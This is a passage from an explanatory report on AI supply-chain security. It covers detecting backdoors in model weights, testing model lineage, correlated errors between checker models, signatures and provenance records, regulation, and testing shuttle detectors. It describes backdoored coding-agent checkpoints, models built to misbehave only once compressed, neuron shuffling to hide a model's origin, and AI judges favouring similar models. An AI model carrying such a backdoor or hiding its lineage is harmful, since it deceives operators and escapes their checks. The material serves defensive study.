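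The AI auditors' scores are better evidence on that point, because nobody had tuned the auditors to this attack. Opus labeled 41% of the altered checkpoints clean. Astra did not label any checkpoint clean. It left 99% of those that were clean undecided, so a tester would almost never get its approval to deploy a model.

False alarms matter a lot when backdoors are rare. Suppose a website hosts 10,000 models and 10 of them have a backdoor. At the rates in the table, the fitted detector would flag about 9 of the 10 and about 970 clean models. Astra would flag about 7 of the 10 and roughly 100 clean models. Either list is much shorter than 10,000, but somebody would still have to investigate the models on it, and nearly all of them would be clean.

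That investigation could be difficult. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) tested whether AI models could find a poisoned or malicious language model by reading its weights as plain text, without running any code. The best ones could often tell which model was suspicious but not what it would do. The experiments used small models, so the task may be harder for the larger models that companies deploy.

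Comparing a model with its declared base is a simpler check. Zeng and colleagues point out that legitimate fine-tuning and compression change weights broadly, whereas their kind of backdoor changes a few weights by a lot. A tester with both files can list the largest changes and see whether they are concentrated in one place. The check depends on the publisher truthfully stating which base it used, and it can't find a backdoor that was already in the base. It might also miss a backdoor that an attacker planted through ordinary training, because the changes could be spread too widely to stand out.

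An operator can also try to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics* (2026), a blog post about a study by Huang and colleagues, calls the results of 115 experiments on coding agents "encouraging but incomplete". An operator therefore can't rely on either detection or removal, and should also limit what the model can do. Zeng and colleagues recommend keeping passwords and production systems out of an agent's reach, logging its commands, and having a person approve the important ones.

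### Testing ancestry without records

When a base model turns out to have a flaw, its users need to know which other models descend from it. Companies rarely record how they change the models they download, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). Even without such records, a tester can compare a model with its possible ancestors.

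If both files are available, the most direct method is to correlate their weights. Developers normally start training from random numbers, so two unrelated models with a million weights in a given layer should have a correlation of roughly 1/√1,000,000, or 0.001, in that layer. Light fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly, so a parent and child usually have a correlation close to 1. The result is rarely in doubt when the two files have the same layout.

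Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can rearrange its weights. Swapping two neurons within a layer, together with their connections, leaves every output the same. After enough swaps, the simple correlation between the model's weights and those of the model it came from falls to almost zero.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues turned this property into a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). If two models are unrelated, the order of the neurons in one has nothing to do with the order in the other, so shuffling one model's neurons shouldn't make the pair any less similar. The tester makes *T* shuffled copies and counts the number *k* that are at least as similar to the second model as the unshuffled original is. The chance of so strong a match between unrelated models is then at most

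*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*T* + 1)

If none of 999 copies is as similar, *p* is 0.001. The researchers applied tests of this kind to all 210 pairs among 21 public models and correctly identified every related pair. Because someone may have reordered a model's neurons deliberately, they also built a second test that first matches neurons by how they respond to inputs. It also worked well, but it doesn't give an exact *p*.

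To judge whether two models are related, Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit compares their architectures, tokenizers (which split text into pieces) and weights. In a test on 111 pairs, it was right 96.4% of the time and missed four related pairs, according to Particle.news' *Cisco Launches Open-Source Toolkit to Verify AI Model Lineage*. These figures and the published F1 score of 0.963, which combines misses and false matches, imply that it recognised 52 of 56 related pairs and made no false matches among 55 unrelated ones. The true false-match rate could still be as high as about 5%. At that rate, a tester who compared one model with all of the roughly 150 base models in Cisco's starter set might get seven or eight false matches.

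The four misses involved extreme distillation or major changes to the model's structure. Distillation is a basic problem for any test based on weights, because a student model can learn from a teacher without copying any of its weights. Comparing outputs could reveal such a link, even when the weights are secret. But two models can also give similar outputs because they trained on the same public text, so matching outputs are weaker evidence of descent than matching weights.

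### Hidden ancestry and country labels

Chang and colleagues applied Cisco's kit and a second method, from VAIL, to NVIDIA's Nemotron models. NVIDIA documents that it built some of them on Alibaba's Qwen, some on Meta's Llama and some on its own base models, so the researchers could check both methods' results against the documented origins. VAIL's method feeds each model the same fixed text and turns the outputs into a list of numbers that serves as a fingerprint.

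For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the nearest 15 of the 184 public models in Cisco's catalogue and the nearest 100 of the 1,159 in VAIL's. For each catalogue, they then divided Qwen's share of these neighbours by its share of the whole catalogue. They call this ratio enrichment, and it is 1 if Qwen models are as common among the neighbours as in the whole catalogue.

| Base of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco (range) | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL (range) |
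|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (7–33%) | 28.1% (0–54%) |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% (7–33%) | 20.4% (1–38%) |
| Llama | 0.0% (0–0%) | 3.9% (0–18%) |
| *Qwen's share of the catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

The enrichment for the Qwen-based models was 1.74 by Cisco's method and 1.89 by VAIL's. Both methods put the three groups in the expected order. Out of 100,000 shuffles of the group labels, only one matched the real ordering by VAIL's method and none did by Cisco's. Traces of Qwen remained despite further training and a new publisher's name.

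The neighbour count is weak evidence of any single model's ancestry, which it was never meant to settle. By Cisco's method, the number of Qwen models among a model's 15 neighbours ranged from one to five, both for Qwen-based models and for those built on NVIDIA's own bases. By VAIL's method, at least one Qwen-based model had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest neighbours. Comparing a model directly with its suspected parent is better suited to establishing its ancestry. Many of the models are also variants of one another, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

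For models built on NVIDIA's own bases, Cisco's method found about as many Qwen neighbours as chance would give, while VAIL's found more. NVIDIA says it has used Qwen models to generate training data, and training on that data could make a model behave like Qwen even if it doesn't share Qwen's weights. Chang and colleagues mention this possibility, but they can't separate its effect from that of differences between the two catalogues and methods.

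A government or company that banned Chinese models based on the publisher's address would allow an NVIDIA model built on Alibaba's weights. It would also block a Qwen model running on a company's own computers, even if Alibaba could not access or update it. Cisco argues that the evidence should depend on the risk. Who hosts and updates a model matters for the risk that a foreign company could read users' data or switch the system off, while the weights and training history matter more for the risk of inherited weaknesses.

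That seems right, although Cisco and VAIL would both benefit from demand for lineage testing. Their study doesn't show, and they don't claim, that Qwen's descendants are less safe than other models. The list of Qwen-based models includes Nemotron-Terminal-8B, one of the models that Zeng's team altered, but American researchers added the backdoor in that experiment.

### Related models as checks on each other

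An operator may use one AI model to check another. For instance, the shuttle mechanic's assistant might look up how tightly to fasten a wheel while a second language model answers the same question and raises an alarm if the answers differ. The check fails when both models give the same wrong answer, which can happen for several reasons when they have a common history. Both may have inherited an error from the same base model or learned it from the same teacher model. If they share a base model that had a backdoor, a single trigger could affect both.

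*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measurements, comparing more than 350 language models. On one public set of test results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four choices per question, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models were more likely to agree on errors if they shared a developer or an architecture.

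Two things determine how often the alarm fails: how often both models are wrong together, and how often they then agree. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors were independent and random, both would give the same wrong answer on

10% × 10% × 1/3 ≈ 0.3% of questions

Now suppose the second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and that they agree on 60% of those. The figure becomes

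10% × 50% × 60% = 3%

The check would miss nine times as many errors as the operator expected. The 50% is only an illustration, and an operator would have to measure the real figure on questions from the actual job.

Simply counting how often two models agree is misleading, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues correct for this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). In a simplified form, their measure is

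*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%. If they are actually right or wrong together on 91% of questions, *κ* is 0.5, which indicates a lot of shared error even though their agreement is only 9 percentage points above chance. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models tend to give. Goel's team found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for how good those models were.

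Buying the second model from another company gives only limited protection against shared errors. Both models may have the same base, as with Nemotron and Qwen. Kim and colleagues also found that the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. Perhaps the models learned from much the same public text, or perhaps the questions that good models still get wrong are the ones with a plausible wrong answer.

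An operator can choose a checker by giving several candidates a few hundred questions that the first model got wrong and picking the one that repeats the fewest of those wrong answers. The operator would first have to exclude candidates that are wrong about everything, since they could differ from the first model and still be useless. For a wheel nut, a program that looks up the figure in the manufacturer's table would be a better check than any of the candidates.

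## What signatures and records of origin prove

When nobody has recorded a model's history, a tester has to infer it, for example by comparing the model's weights with another's to see whether the two are related. Developers can instead record what they do as they work and protect the record against later changes. The basic tools for this are free and well understood, but each establishes only one fairly narrow fact.

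### Hashes and signatures

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit string. Changing one pixel in an image gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. The shuttle's engineers can hash the detector they downloaded and compare the result with the value on the publisher's website. If the two match, the file has not changed since the publisher hashed it.

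A matching hash does not show whether the file was changed before the hash was computed. It is also weak evidence against later changes if the file and the hash come from the same website, because an intruder who replaced one could replace the other.

To sign files, a publisher creates two linked keys, keeps one private and makes the other public. Software signs each file's hash with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. An intruder who replaces a file cannot produce a valid signature for the replacement without the private key.

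The user still has to know that the public key belongs to the right company and that nobody has stolen the private one. Certificates from a trusted authority help confirm who owns the public key, and keys that expire quickly limit the damage from theft. The user also has to decide whether to believe the signer. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises users to choose whose claims they accept and to stop trusting anyone who signs a false one, but this doesn't protect them from a signer's first false claim.

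A model usually consists of several files, such as weights and settings. If the publisher signed each one separately, an attacker could pair new weights with an old settings file and every signature would still be valid. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that avoids this by listing the hashes of all the files and signing the whole list. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all of its own models in its public catalogue this way since March 2025.

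### When users run a different file

Many people never run the files that the publisher signed, only a compressed copy that someone else has usually made. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a signature on the original gives no assurance about the copy. The person who made the copy could sign it too, but that signature would verify whether or not the person was honest.

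A user could link a compressed model to its original by repeating the compression and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai checked whether publishers provide enough information to do this, using the 200 most-downloaded collections of models in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. Two collections contained no model file. None of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the compression, although the original weights and other inputs were available for up to 75% of them.

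All 198 lacked a record of how the compression program was built. This matters because some builds round once when calculating *a* × *b* + *c* and others round twice. The tiny difference can change the scale the program uses for a block of weights, so the stored bytes differ even though nobody cheated.

Liu and Tsai also tried to recreate eight compressed files from four of the collections. Using only the published description, they matched one. When they read the number format of each part of the model from the compressed file and controlled the rounding, they matched seven on one common type of processor and five on another. Forcing every build to round in the same way made no measurable difference to quality in the one model they tested. Publishers could therefore fix most of the problem with a few extra lines of documentation. The result of zero out of 198 also slightly overstates the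 problem, since the file format has no field for these details and a user willing to guess the settings could have recreated at least three of the files.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues designed models that misbehave only once compressed. Repeating the compression can't expose such a model, because even an honest converter would produce the harmful version, and the repeated result would match it perfectly.

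### Linking data, code and model

A signature on a finished model reveals nothing about its training. Stokes, England and Kane, in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, describe VAMP, a Microsoft design from 2021 that extends signing to the whole process. It is based on manifests, which are signed records containing an object's hash and some facts about it. For the shuttle, it would work like this:

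1. The image supplier hashes the street images and their labels, puts the hashes in a manifest and signs it.
2. The developers of the training software do the same for their code.
3. Before training, the shuttle's engineers check every signature, recompute every hash and go ahead only if everything matches.
4. After training, they sign a manifest for the new detector. It points back to the manifests of the street images and of the downloaded detector they started from.
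5. Before anyone uses the new detector, software checks its manifest in the same way.

Anyone can follow the pointers to trace the detector's ancestry as far back as the manifests go. VAMP also records each manifest, or its hash, in a public ledger that preserves the order of entries, so a supplier can't write a manifest today and claim it existed last year.

The fourth step depends on the engineers' honesty. They could train on one dataset and sign a manifest that points to another, and every check would still pass. Stokes and colleagues describe a design and do not report testing it against attackers. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes two later systems that reduce the reliance on engineers' honesty. AIBoMGen produces a signed record during training, and Atlas uses protected hardware that can certify what it ran. Users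 have to trust the training platform or the chip maker, but they no longer depend entirely on the developer's word.

OpenSSF Model Signing is more widely used than VAMP's full chain but covers less. In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues still listed the sources of training data among the details they hoped to add.

### Component lists, datasheets and model cards

A component list, often called an AI bill of materials, names the datasets, base models and software that went into a system, in a form that a computer can search. If every vendor supplied one, the shuttle operator could search by name for the two detectors that missed the person wearing the patterned T-shirt, and find out within minutes whether it was using either. But the list's accuracy depends on whoever filled it in, and a name without a hash doesn't identify the exact version.

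Datasheets and model cards are written for people to read, and they are the most useful documents for judging whether a dataset or model is suitable. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traces datasheets to Gebru and colleagues, who wanted every dataset to come with an account of its contents, collection and intended uses. Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which describe a model's performance and limitations.

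Erfan and colleagues measured how much of this information comes with public models. In 2026 they used a tool to generate component lists for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each on Hugging Face, the largest public website for sharing models.

| Information found | Share of models |
|---|---|
| License | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Research paper | 13.5% |
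| Safety risks | 9.8% |
| Meaningful description | 0.2% |

Some of the figures are probably low because the tool missed information. It found no statement of intended use for any of the models, which is hard to believe because model cards exist partly to provide one. The figure for descriptions may be too low for the same reason.

Jewitt and colleagues found a lower share for datasets in a different sample from the same site. In August 2025 they selected 152,246 models that at least one user had "liked", or that were ancestors of such a model. They could link only 39,942 (26%) to an identifiable training dataset, even counting datasets named by a model's ancestors. They also found that 96.5% of 1,015 datasets labelled with a popular open-source license did not include its text.

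Records also get lost as people reuse each other's work. Jewitt and colleagues tracked the copyright notices that common open-source licenses require people to keep. The notices were kept in 27.6% of models trained on datasets with complete license documents, and in only 5.8% of applications built on models with complete license documents. These are legal notices rather than provenance records, but people have to copy both by hand between projects, and here they had a legal reason to do so.

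Signatures were rarer still on Hugging Face in 2023. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found about 1,240 signed changes among 2.02 million, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. On Maven Central, a collection of Java software that requires signatures, 97.1% of files were signed, but only 73% of the signatures were valid. Most of the others failed because of expired, missing or faulty keys. Requiring signatures evidently gets people to sign, but a site also has to help them manage their keys.

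Companies often don't know what they are using either. In a survey of 18 people from 13 organisations for Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), 78% said their organisation had only limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The sample is too small for the exact percentage to mean much.

### Perfect records of bad labels

Suppose the shuttle operator buys 20,000 street images from a supplier that keeps flawless records. The supplier told its annotators to ignore people on scooters, perhaps because an earlier customer wanted only pedestrians on foot. The annotators followed the rule carefully and drew no boxes around the 600 people on scooters in the images.

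The supplier hashes the images and labels and signs the manifest. The engineers verify the signature and recompute the hashes, which match. They train the detector, sign its manifest and install it. The shuttle's computer confirms that the file is authentic, but none of these checks reveals that the detector has learned to treat people on scooters as background.

No step in this chain failed. The hashes protected the labels from alteration, but the labels were wrong before anyone hashed them. If an engineer noticed the problem and added the 600 boxes, the corrected labels would no longer match the supplier's manifest, so the software would reject them and keep accepting the faulty ones until somebody signed a new version.

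A signature on the stroke and diabetes tables on Kaggle would have shown who uploaded them and that nobody had changed a row since, but not whether the patients existed. It might still have been useful, because researchers would have known whom to ask.

### Signing live data

Operational data can also carry signatures. Ordinary civilian positioning signals contain no proof of origin, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can imitate them. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, offers a free service called OSNMA that adds authentication codes to its messages. Each code depends on a secret key that the satellites broadcast only afterwards, so a forger cannot calculate the right code in time. Once the key arrives, the receiver uses it to check the code, and confirms that the key itself is genuine using a signed starting value. The receiver also needs a roughly correct clock,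 because anyone can forge a code once its key is public.

The codes protect the contents of the messages but not their arrival times, which a receiver uses to work out its position. An attacker could pick up the real signals at the depot and rebroadcast them beside the shuttle. Every code would be correct, yet the receiver would place the shuttle at the depot. The service doesn't prevent jamming either, although a shuttle that detects it has lost its position is safer than one that uses a false one.

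A camera can hold a private key in a protected chip and sign each frame along with its number and the time. The braking computer can then reject frames inserted after the camera and replays of old ones. This would have stopped the camera half of Khan and Hasan's attack in the form they tested, because they edited the images directly.

A signing camera would not have stopped the spinning infrared display that Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues put in front of traffic signs. The infrared light entered the lens, so the camera would have signed every misleading frame. It would also sign a sharp image of a life-size photograph on the back of a van, or a blurred image taken through mud. The signature shows that a particular camera recorded the picture. The shuttle needs another kind of sensor or some knowledge of the road to find out whether the scene is deceptive.

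### What records make easier

Records are most useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose the image supplier discovers that an intruder had access to its systems from 3 March. If it recorded every image's hash in a ledger, any image that still matches an entry from before that date is free of the intruder's changes, and the engineers need to examine only the rest. They can then follow the pointers to every detector trained on a suspect image, remove those images and retrain the detectors.

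Without such records, they would have to distrust the whole collection and use statistical tests to find out which models descend from it. The records must also be detailed enough to identify which images were altered, since a single hash for all 20,000 shows only that something has changed. If the supplier had mislabelled the images from the beginning, the date of the intrusion would be irrelevant.

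Signed records also help to assign responsibility. If the supplier signed the labels and the engineers can show they used them unchanged, the missing scooters are the supplier's mistake. But if the supplier's datasheet stated that the labels excluded scooters, the engineers are at fault. An investigator could settle this from the documents instead of relying on memories.

A signature can protect a producer from blame for somebody else's tampering, but if the model was already dangerous when the producer signed it, the signature is evidence against the producer. CoSAI therefore goes too far when it writes that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". Elsewhere in the same guidance, CoSAI more carefully states that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

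### Official advice

In May 2025 the NSA, CISA and partner agencies published ten recommended practices for protecting AI data. The agencies advise organisations to record where data came from in a signed database that only accepts additions, to check hashes whenever they store or move data, and to sign the original data. Anyone who later changes the data should sign the new version. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the developer should stop the run and audit the database.

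This is sensible advice for a company that controls its own data. It is harder to apply to text and images gathered from the open web, where there may be no trusted original to hash. The agencies acknowledge this and suggest, for example, accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. That makes an attacker's work harder, but it also discards rare pairs and would accept a mistake repeated on many sites. The agencies recommend that organisations without the resources to check such data not use it for now.

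The agencies also want suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. The word "known" makes this certification much weaker, because a supplier that never looks for problems can sign it truthfully. A buyer would learn more by asking what the supplier checked, how many records it examined and what it found.

RAND's *Data Provenance*, part of a guide to AI security, recommends similar tools, including hashes, signatures, watermarks and component lists. It draws heavily on material from companies that sell related products or services, and it does not compare how well the methods work. It also suggests scoring a source's trustworthiness by signals such as citation counts and institutional affiliation, but citation counts would have made the Kaggle stroke table look trustworthy.

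### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of this advice into law for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used in medicine, hiring and critical infrastructure. Article 10 requires developers to have suitable practices for managing data, including how they collected, labelled and cleaned it and where it came from. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. A correctly signed dataset that left out people on scooters could fail this requirement. Developers must also consider where the system will be used, so images taken only in summer would be a problem for a route with icy winters.

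Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to make a system robust, but does not require it or set a test for whether the backups could fail together. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against data poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes and tampering with pre-trained components. Neither article requires hashes or signatures, so developers can choose their own methods.

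None of these duties applied yet in December 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The trade association Leaseurope reports that they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to high-risk systems built into products from 2 August 2028. Stand-alone systems had been due to comply on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review gives medical devices as an example of products with built-in systems.

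The Act as adopted in 2024 does not apply Articles 10 and 15 directly to road vehicles. Instead, the European Commission must take such requirements into account when it writes rules under vehicle-approval law. A shuttle operator in Europe will therefore have to look in those rules for its duties on training data, and it cannot tell from either of the new dates when those duties will begin.

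## Testing whether data, sensors and model suit the task

Even if a law requires suitable data and a signature shows who released the model, someone still has to test whether the whole shuttle works on its route. Testing the detector alone is not enough, because it could find every pedestrian in the test images and the shuttle could still fail to brake if an engineer had set the braking threshold too high.

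### The Sandia method

Smith and colleagues based their method on red teaming, in which a team attacks a system to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. Smith (2023), in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Artificial Intelligence Components*, explains how this differs from ordinary testing. Ordinary testers compare a system with its requirements, while a red team looks for weaknesses even in a system that meets them. The method has eight stages:

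1. Agree on the goal and scope. The testers ask the people responsible for the system which failures worry them most, and decide which attackers to consider.
2. Choose a team with experts in machine learning, in attacks on it and in the job itself. The team should be independent of the developers, so that nobody risks their career by reporting a problem.
3. Read the documents and, if possible, interview the developers before touching the system.
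4. Find the places where someone could affect the model, such as data feeds and settings files.
5. Identify likely weaknesses and plan how to test them.
6. Carry out the attacks and tests, and record their effects on the rest of the system.
7. Work out what each finding means for the job, and suggest remedies.
8. Write a report detailed enough for others to repeat the work, including what the team could not test.

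The team assesses the infrastructure around the model, the model's performance, and attacks on the model itself. For the shuttle's infrastructure, the testers would check who can replace the detector file or change the braking threshold. To assess performance, they inspect the training data, compare them with data from the route, review the code and, if possible, train the model again independently. Attacks on the model include poisoned data and a printed pattern that hides a person.

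This work requires a lot of access. Smith and colleagues rate how badly an assessment needs each of 14 kinds of material or help. "Critical" means that the team cannot complete that part satisfactorily without it. "High" means the team needs it but can find another way, usually at extra cost. Half of the 14 are critical overall:

| Material | Infrastructure | Performance | Attacks on the model | Overall |
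|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Low | Critical | Critical | Critical |
| Evaluation data | Low | Critical | Critical | Critical |
| Machine learning source code | Medium | Critical | High | Critical |
| Trained model | Medium | High | Critical | Critical |
| Model as installed | Critical | High | High | Critical |
| Other system components | Critical | Low | Low | Critical |
| Operational environment | Critical | Low | Low | Critical |

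The method rates documentation only medium. Its low rating of the operational environment for performance is harder to understand, because it also asks testers to compare the training data with samples from the place of use. A shuttle tester should treat access to the route as critical for performance too.

After the tests, the team rates the model's performance risk as high, medium or low in four areas. The two ends of the scale look roughly like this:

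| Area | High risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Withheld, undocumented, badly biased or unlike the data in service | Documented, reviewed by experts and similar to the data in service |
| Model evaluation | The score does not reflect the job, or nobody can reproduce it | Clear criteria and reproducible results |
| Model in service | Nobody watches for changes | The operator compares live data with the training assumptions and can update the model |
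| Trust in outputs | No explanations, uncertainty estimates or defences against attack | All three in place, with explanations checked by an expert |

The rubric gives a withheld dataset the same rating as one known to be bad. This caution is sensible, but the report should specify which case applies because the remedies differ. The rubric also has no numerical limits and no rule for how many high ratings should stop a project, so two careful teams could rate the same shuttle differently.

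### Guidance from the US Defense Department

Sandia's testers may arrive when the system is nearly finished. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls for involving testers much earlier, while the buyer can still make access to data part of the contract. It distinguishes between verifying and validating a dataset. Verification checks whether the data are fit for training and testing a model, for example whether they are correctly labelled, sufficient and free from poisoning. Validation checks whether they suit the intended mission and cover the conditions in which people will use the system.

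The guidebook also has testers check what the developers were trying to maximise. One of its examples is a chemical weapons detector. If the contract rewards only detecting attacks, training will favour a model that raises many false alarms, perhaps too many for soldiers to use it. A shuttle contract that rewarded only detecting pedestrians could likewise produce a vehicle that brakes for shadows.

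*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem. Separate teams can each approve a system while missing a danger that falls between their responsibilities. A security team might test the software for familiar weaknesses, and a safety board might approve the machinery, without either checking whether a deceptive image could make a robot move dangerously. The framework therefore uses all the evidence to support one claim, that within its defined scope the system will do its job without unacceptable risk for as long as it is in use. Developers break this claim into smaller ones and support each with evidence. The people responsible then decide whether to accept the argument.

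The work has three phases: preparing the claims, establishing them through repeated tests and improvements, and maintaining them in service. The last phase is the framework's main advantage over a single inspection, because operators have to reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever they identify an unexpected risk. But the framework leaves the developer to set the criteria for acceptable performance and risk, such as how many pedestrians the system may miss, so a weak system could pass if the developer chose easy criteria and nobody objected. The framework is still a good way to organise evidence, and the shuttle assessment below uses its basic form.

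### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of datasets

Road vehicles have their own guidance in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800. It says developers should manage a dataset much as they would a safety-related part, with requirements, a design, checks and maintenance. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) says developers must look for shortcomings in the data that could make the system break a safety requirement, then prevent or reduce them. They must also be able to trace each data requirement to a safety requirement on the AI system.

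*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil et al., 2025) lists the dataset properties that developers should consider: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. For example, a dataset with no night images is incomplete if the vehicle will drive at night.

Hawkins uses a stop-sign detector for British roads as an example. The safety analysis produces a requirement that the detector find stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. The developers have about 52,000 images from Germany, so they remove those with signs that Britain does not use. This satisfies a requirement that every sign in the data appear on British roads, but it can't add British signs missing from the German collection. The developers also start from a model that somebody else used in a driverless truck,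 because they expect a truck to meet similar scenes, which is plausible but needs to be tested.

A detector can meet the 95% requirement and still miss the same sign every time. If a test includes 20 stop signs that each appear in the same number of frames, a detector that finds 19 of them every time they appear and never finds the twentieth would score 95%, but the vehicle would drive past one stop sign in 20. A tester should therefore count how many signs or pedestrians were detected, as well as in how many frames.

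Hawkins also wants the detector to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The Defense Department's guidebook warns against such comparisons because they don't specify whether the system must match the average person or the best one, and whether it must do so on average or at its worst. A tester would need a figure, such as a minimum detection distance at a stated visibility.

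ISO/PAS 8800 does not supply such figures. ISO explains that the range of uses is too wide for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptable level of risk. Werling and colleagues add that the document assumes somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI, which is one of the hardest parts of the job. According to ISO, the document also covers only vehicles in series production, so a shuttle converted in small numbers might fall outside it.

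The guidance is likely to change soon. In February 2026 ISO marked the 2024 document for revision, and in October it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, which will contain general requirements. A separate project, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, began in June.

### Comparing training data with data from the route

All of these guides include a check of whether the training data resemble the data in service. A tester can compare the two by eye but may miss a difference that a model would detect. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes a common alternative, the classifier two-sample test. The tester mixes training images with images from the route and trains a second model to tell which collection each image came from. If the two collections are alike, the second model will do no better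 than chance.

Suppose the tester tries it on 1,000 images that it has not seen, half from each collection, and it gets 600 right. Guessing would get about 500 right, with a standard error, or typical chance variation, of

√(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 16

The result is 100 above chance, or about six standard errors. The odds of doing so well by luck are less than one in a billion, so the collections almost certainly differ.

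The classifier's accuracy also gives a rough idea of how much the two collections differ. The best possible classifier is right with probability (1 + *D*)/2, where *D* is the smallest share of one collection that somebody would have to replace to make it match the other. An accuracy of 60% therefore means that *D* is at least about 20%. *D* is more informative than the number of standard errors above chance, which also grows with the size of the test. An accuracy of 60% on 100 images is only two standard errors above chance, while 50.5% on 100,000 images is more than three, although so small a difference would rarely matter.

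This arithmetic works only if the 1,000 images are independent of one another. If they came from ten drives, the classifier might recognise a dirty windscreen from one drive and get a hundred answers right for that reason. The tester should keep whole drives out of the classifier's training data and test it on widely separated images from many of those drives. An accuracy of 50% doesn't prove that the collections match, because a better classifier might find a difference that this one missed.

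The tester must then find out what differs. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can help, because it compares one measurement at a time, such as the average brightness of each image. It calculates the share of images below each brightness level in both collections and finds the largest difference between the two shares. A tester who tries 20 such measurements at the usual 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if nothing differs.

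These tests examine a whole batch of images. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) distinguishes them from methods that check each input separately. The operator could run a batch test at the depot every week and use a single-image method on the road to slow the shuttle when an image is unusual. At ten frames a second, a method that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary frames would raise a false alarm about every ten seconds, so the software would have to wait for several flagged frames in a row before slowing the shuttle.

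### When a difference matters

A detected difference can be harmless. If the shuttle's pictures are slightly bluer than the camera car's, a classifier could tell the two collections apart almost perfectly even though the detector finds pedestrians equally well in both. Recording the collections on different streets has the same effect, because the classifier can recognise buildings.

*Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) treats finding harmful covariate shift as a separate problem. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. A tester can then estimate the harm by measuring the detector's performance under each condition and weighting the results by how often each condition occurs on the route.

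Suppose a camera detector misses 1% of pedestrians in daylight and 6% at dusk. If 5% of the encounters in its original test were at dusk, its overall miss rate was

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 6% = 1.25%

If 30% of encounters on the route are at dusk, the rate becomes

0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 6% = 2.5%

The detector has not changed, but it now misses twice as many people. This estimate assumes that dusk on the route resembles dusk in the test, so the tester should still label some images from the route and check the estimate against them.

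It is harder to notice when two collections look identical but their labels mean different things. If the supplier that left out people on scooters had filmed the shuttle's own route, a classifier could only guess which collection a picture came from, because the pictures would be alike. No test of the images alone can find this problem. The tester has to read the labelling rules and have other people label a sample according to the operator's rules.

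The meaning of a label can also change over time. If a hospital adopts a lower blood-sugar limit for diagnosing diabetes, some patients with unchanged test results move from "healthy" to "diabetic". A model trained under the old limit will misclassify them, and a comparison of patient records before and after the change may show nothing unusual.

### Why the test data need an independent source

Developers commonly set aside 10% to 30% of their data for testing, according to the Department of Defense, but those data usually come from the same source as the rest. Abbaspour and colleagues consider independence breached if all the data come from the same streets, weather and traffic.

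Developers can also make a test set less reliable by using it repeatedly. Suppose they train 20 detectors that would each be right on 90% of new images, and test them all on the same 500 images. Chance alone would typically move each score by about 1.3 percentage points. If the detectors' errors were unrelated, the best of the 20 would score about 92.5% on average, even though it was no better than the rest. Related errors would reduce this effect but probably not remove it.

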